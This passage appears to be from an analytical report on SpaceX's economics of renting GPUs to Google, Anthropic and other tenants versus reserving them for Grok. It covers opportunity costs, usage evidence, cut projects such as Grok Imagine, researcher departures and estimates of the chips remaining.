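Some coverage of the Times report also overstated how much the rentals earn. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) and *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) both say the rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. IT之家 attributes that share to the whole AI unit, which fits the third-quarter accounts, where the AI segment supplied 52% of revenue and rent at most 44%.

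### What it costs to keep a GPU for Grok

Each GPU that SpaceX keeps for Grok has an opportunity cost, which is the rent SpaceX could have earned on it. This cost doesn't appear as an expense in the accounts, but it can be larger than the cost of owning the chip.

On the contract figures reported by Fortune, Google pays about $100,000 a year for each GPU, and Anthropic's original terms come to about $46,000.

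Grok earns nowhere near enough to match that. In May, an analyst named Chkaiban told Fortune that Grok's annualized revenue was below $1 billion. At Google's rate, 10,000 GPUs would bring in the same amount:

$1 billion ÷ $100,000 = 10,000 GPUs

Grok's revenue has probably grown since then, but the third-quarter accounts show how large it could be at most. Excluding advertising and the rent from Anthropic and Reflection AI, the AI segment had about $1.5 billion of revenue, or $6.2 billion a year. That includes X subscriptions, Cursor and Google's early payments. Even if Grok had earned all of it, it would only equal the rent Google pays for about 61,000 GPUs.

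Whether training is worth the lost rent is harder to judge. A three-month run on 100,000 GPUs would mean forgoing $2.5 billion in rent. To earn that back, SpaceX would need about 7 million more subscribers paying, say, $30 a month for a year. It had 1.9 million subscribers in March. Business customers may pay much more per person, which helps explain why xAI has concentrated on coding.

Renting also makes efficiency more valuable. If xAI raised its MFU from 11% to 40%, it could do the work of 100,000 chips with 27,500. Renting out the other 72,500 to someone like Google would bring in $7.3 billion a year. Musk's demand for weekly reports seems more reasonable with that much money involved.

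But today's rent can be higher than the real cost of keeping chips for Grok. SpaceX loses that income only if another customer would pay the same price, and the chip shortage won't last forever. Epoch AI's estimate of $48.7 billion for the 670,000 chips at the Colossus campus, cited by Heffernan, works out to about $73,000 per chip, including the buildings. Spread over five years, that is less than $15,000 a year, about a seventh of Google's rent. Once SpaceX can quickly add chips for everyone who wants them, the cost of keeping one for Grok will be closer to the price of another chip.

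Advisor Perspectives argued in May that leasing computers has much better margins than selling AI directly. That has been true of Grok so far, but it may not be true of a model that customers prefer to its rivals. Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, made this distinction in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), where he considered rent good for SpaceX in the short run but a worse business in the long run.

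According to Faisal, Musk has told employees that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores, and that AI companies that can't cover the cost of their chips may go bankrupt or end up renting them out. By that standard, the Grok team has to show that its use of the chips is worth more than the monthly rent a tenant pays.

### Are more people using Grok?

SpaceX said in its third-quarter results that use of Grok had grown. That is plausible after three new models, but there is little evidence for it. The Similarweb and Apptopia figures that showed Grok losing users in the spring stop before Grok 4.5 came out, so they can't be used to check the claim. SpaceX's own count of 117 million monthly users dates from March.

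Revenue figures don't clearly show how Grok fared after the lease. Between the second and third quarters, the AI segment's revenue from sources other than advertising and Anthropic's rent rose by about $1.3 billion. Reflection's new contract accounted for $450 million of that. The rest came from a combination of Grok, X subscriptions, Google's early payments and about six weeks of sales from Cursor. Grok's prices are also low enough that developers could use it much more without adding much revenue.

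Analysts' opinions of Grok's competitive position hadn't improved much. In August Johnson said SpaceX had computing power to rent out because Grok had failed to impress. In November Nicholas Owens of Morningstar, quoted by IT之家, still didn't consider Grok a leading model and said rent was bringing in far more money than the model.

### What SpaceX cut

In September SpaceX ended its animated AI girlfriends, which users could talk to and which Musk had promoted himself. That fall it also moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla that was meant to turn Grok into an AI office worker. The early work included getting it to play the video games Diablo and League of Legends. The team didn't meet Musk's expectations, and its Tesla engineers moved to work on Grok's core models and coding.

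The largest cut came in November, when xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. He wrote in a memo that the change would align staff and resources with the company's main business priorities. The breakup makes major improvements to Grok Imagine less likely, though it doesn't necessarily mean the product will be withdrawn. Image tools probably helped draw people to Grok in January, so SpaceX may lose some casual users.

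These cuts look like a retreat from consumer entertainment. At least some of the engineers stayed on Grok, and that same month Nicolls told staff how far they were behind Anthropic, whose strength is in coding and office work.

The loss of experienced researchers is a more worrying sign. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt reported for The Information that more than 50 of Grok's researchers and engineers had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February. Some had gone to Meta and to Thinking Machines, another AI lab. The total includes layoffs and firings, so SpaceX wanted some of them to go. But losing so many people who knew the old system probably didn't help xAI deliver Grok 5 on time.

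### How many chips Grok still has

SpaceX hasn't published how it divides its GPUs between Grok and its tenants. Based on Epoch AI's count and SpaceX's rate of construction, Grok would have about 60,000 to 200,000 GPUs left in December if SpaceX delivers everything it has promised.

Musk's own figures suggest that Grok has more chips than other estimates do. He has said that the company added more than 1 million AI chips after it built Colossus 1, according to IT之家. If about 1 million are running, and tenants are due between 674,000 and 807,000, Grok has roughly 190,000 to 330,000. His total may include chips that SpaceX has bought but not yet switched on, so the lower estimates seem safer.

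SpaceX may not have delivered every rented chip. Faisal, citing the Times, puts Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month instead of $920 million. If Google is paying only for what it has received, it has about 96,000 of the 110,000 GPUs it rented.

SpaceX no longer believed in Grok, and keeping chips for it was expensive. At Google's rate, keeping even 60,000 newer chips for Grok means giving up as much as $6 billion a year in rent, and keeping 200,000 means giving up as much as $20 billion.

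In November SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas, which could serve Grok or paying customers. SpaceX could also take chips back in the spring of 2027, when its contracts with Anthropic and Google can first end. By then Musk's deadline for Grok 5 to beat Opus 5.5 will have passed, and SpaceX should have a better idea of whether Grok can make good use of the chips.
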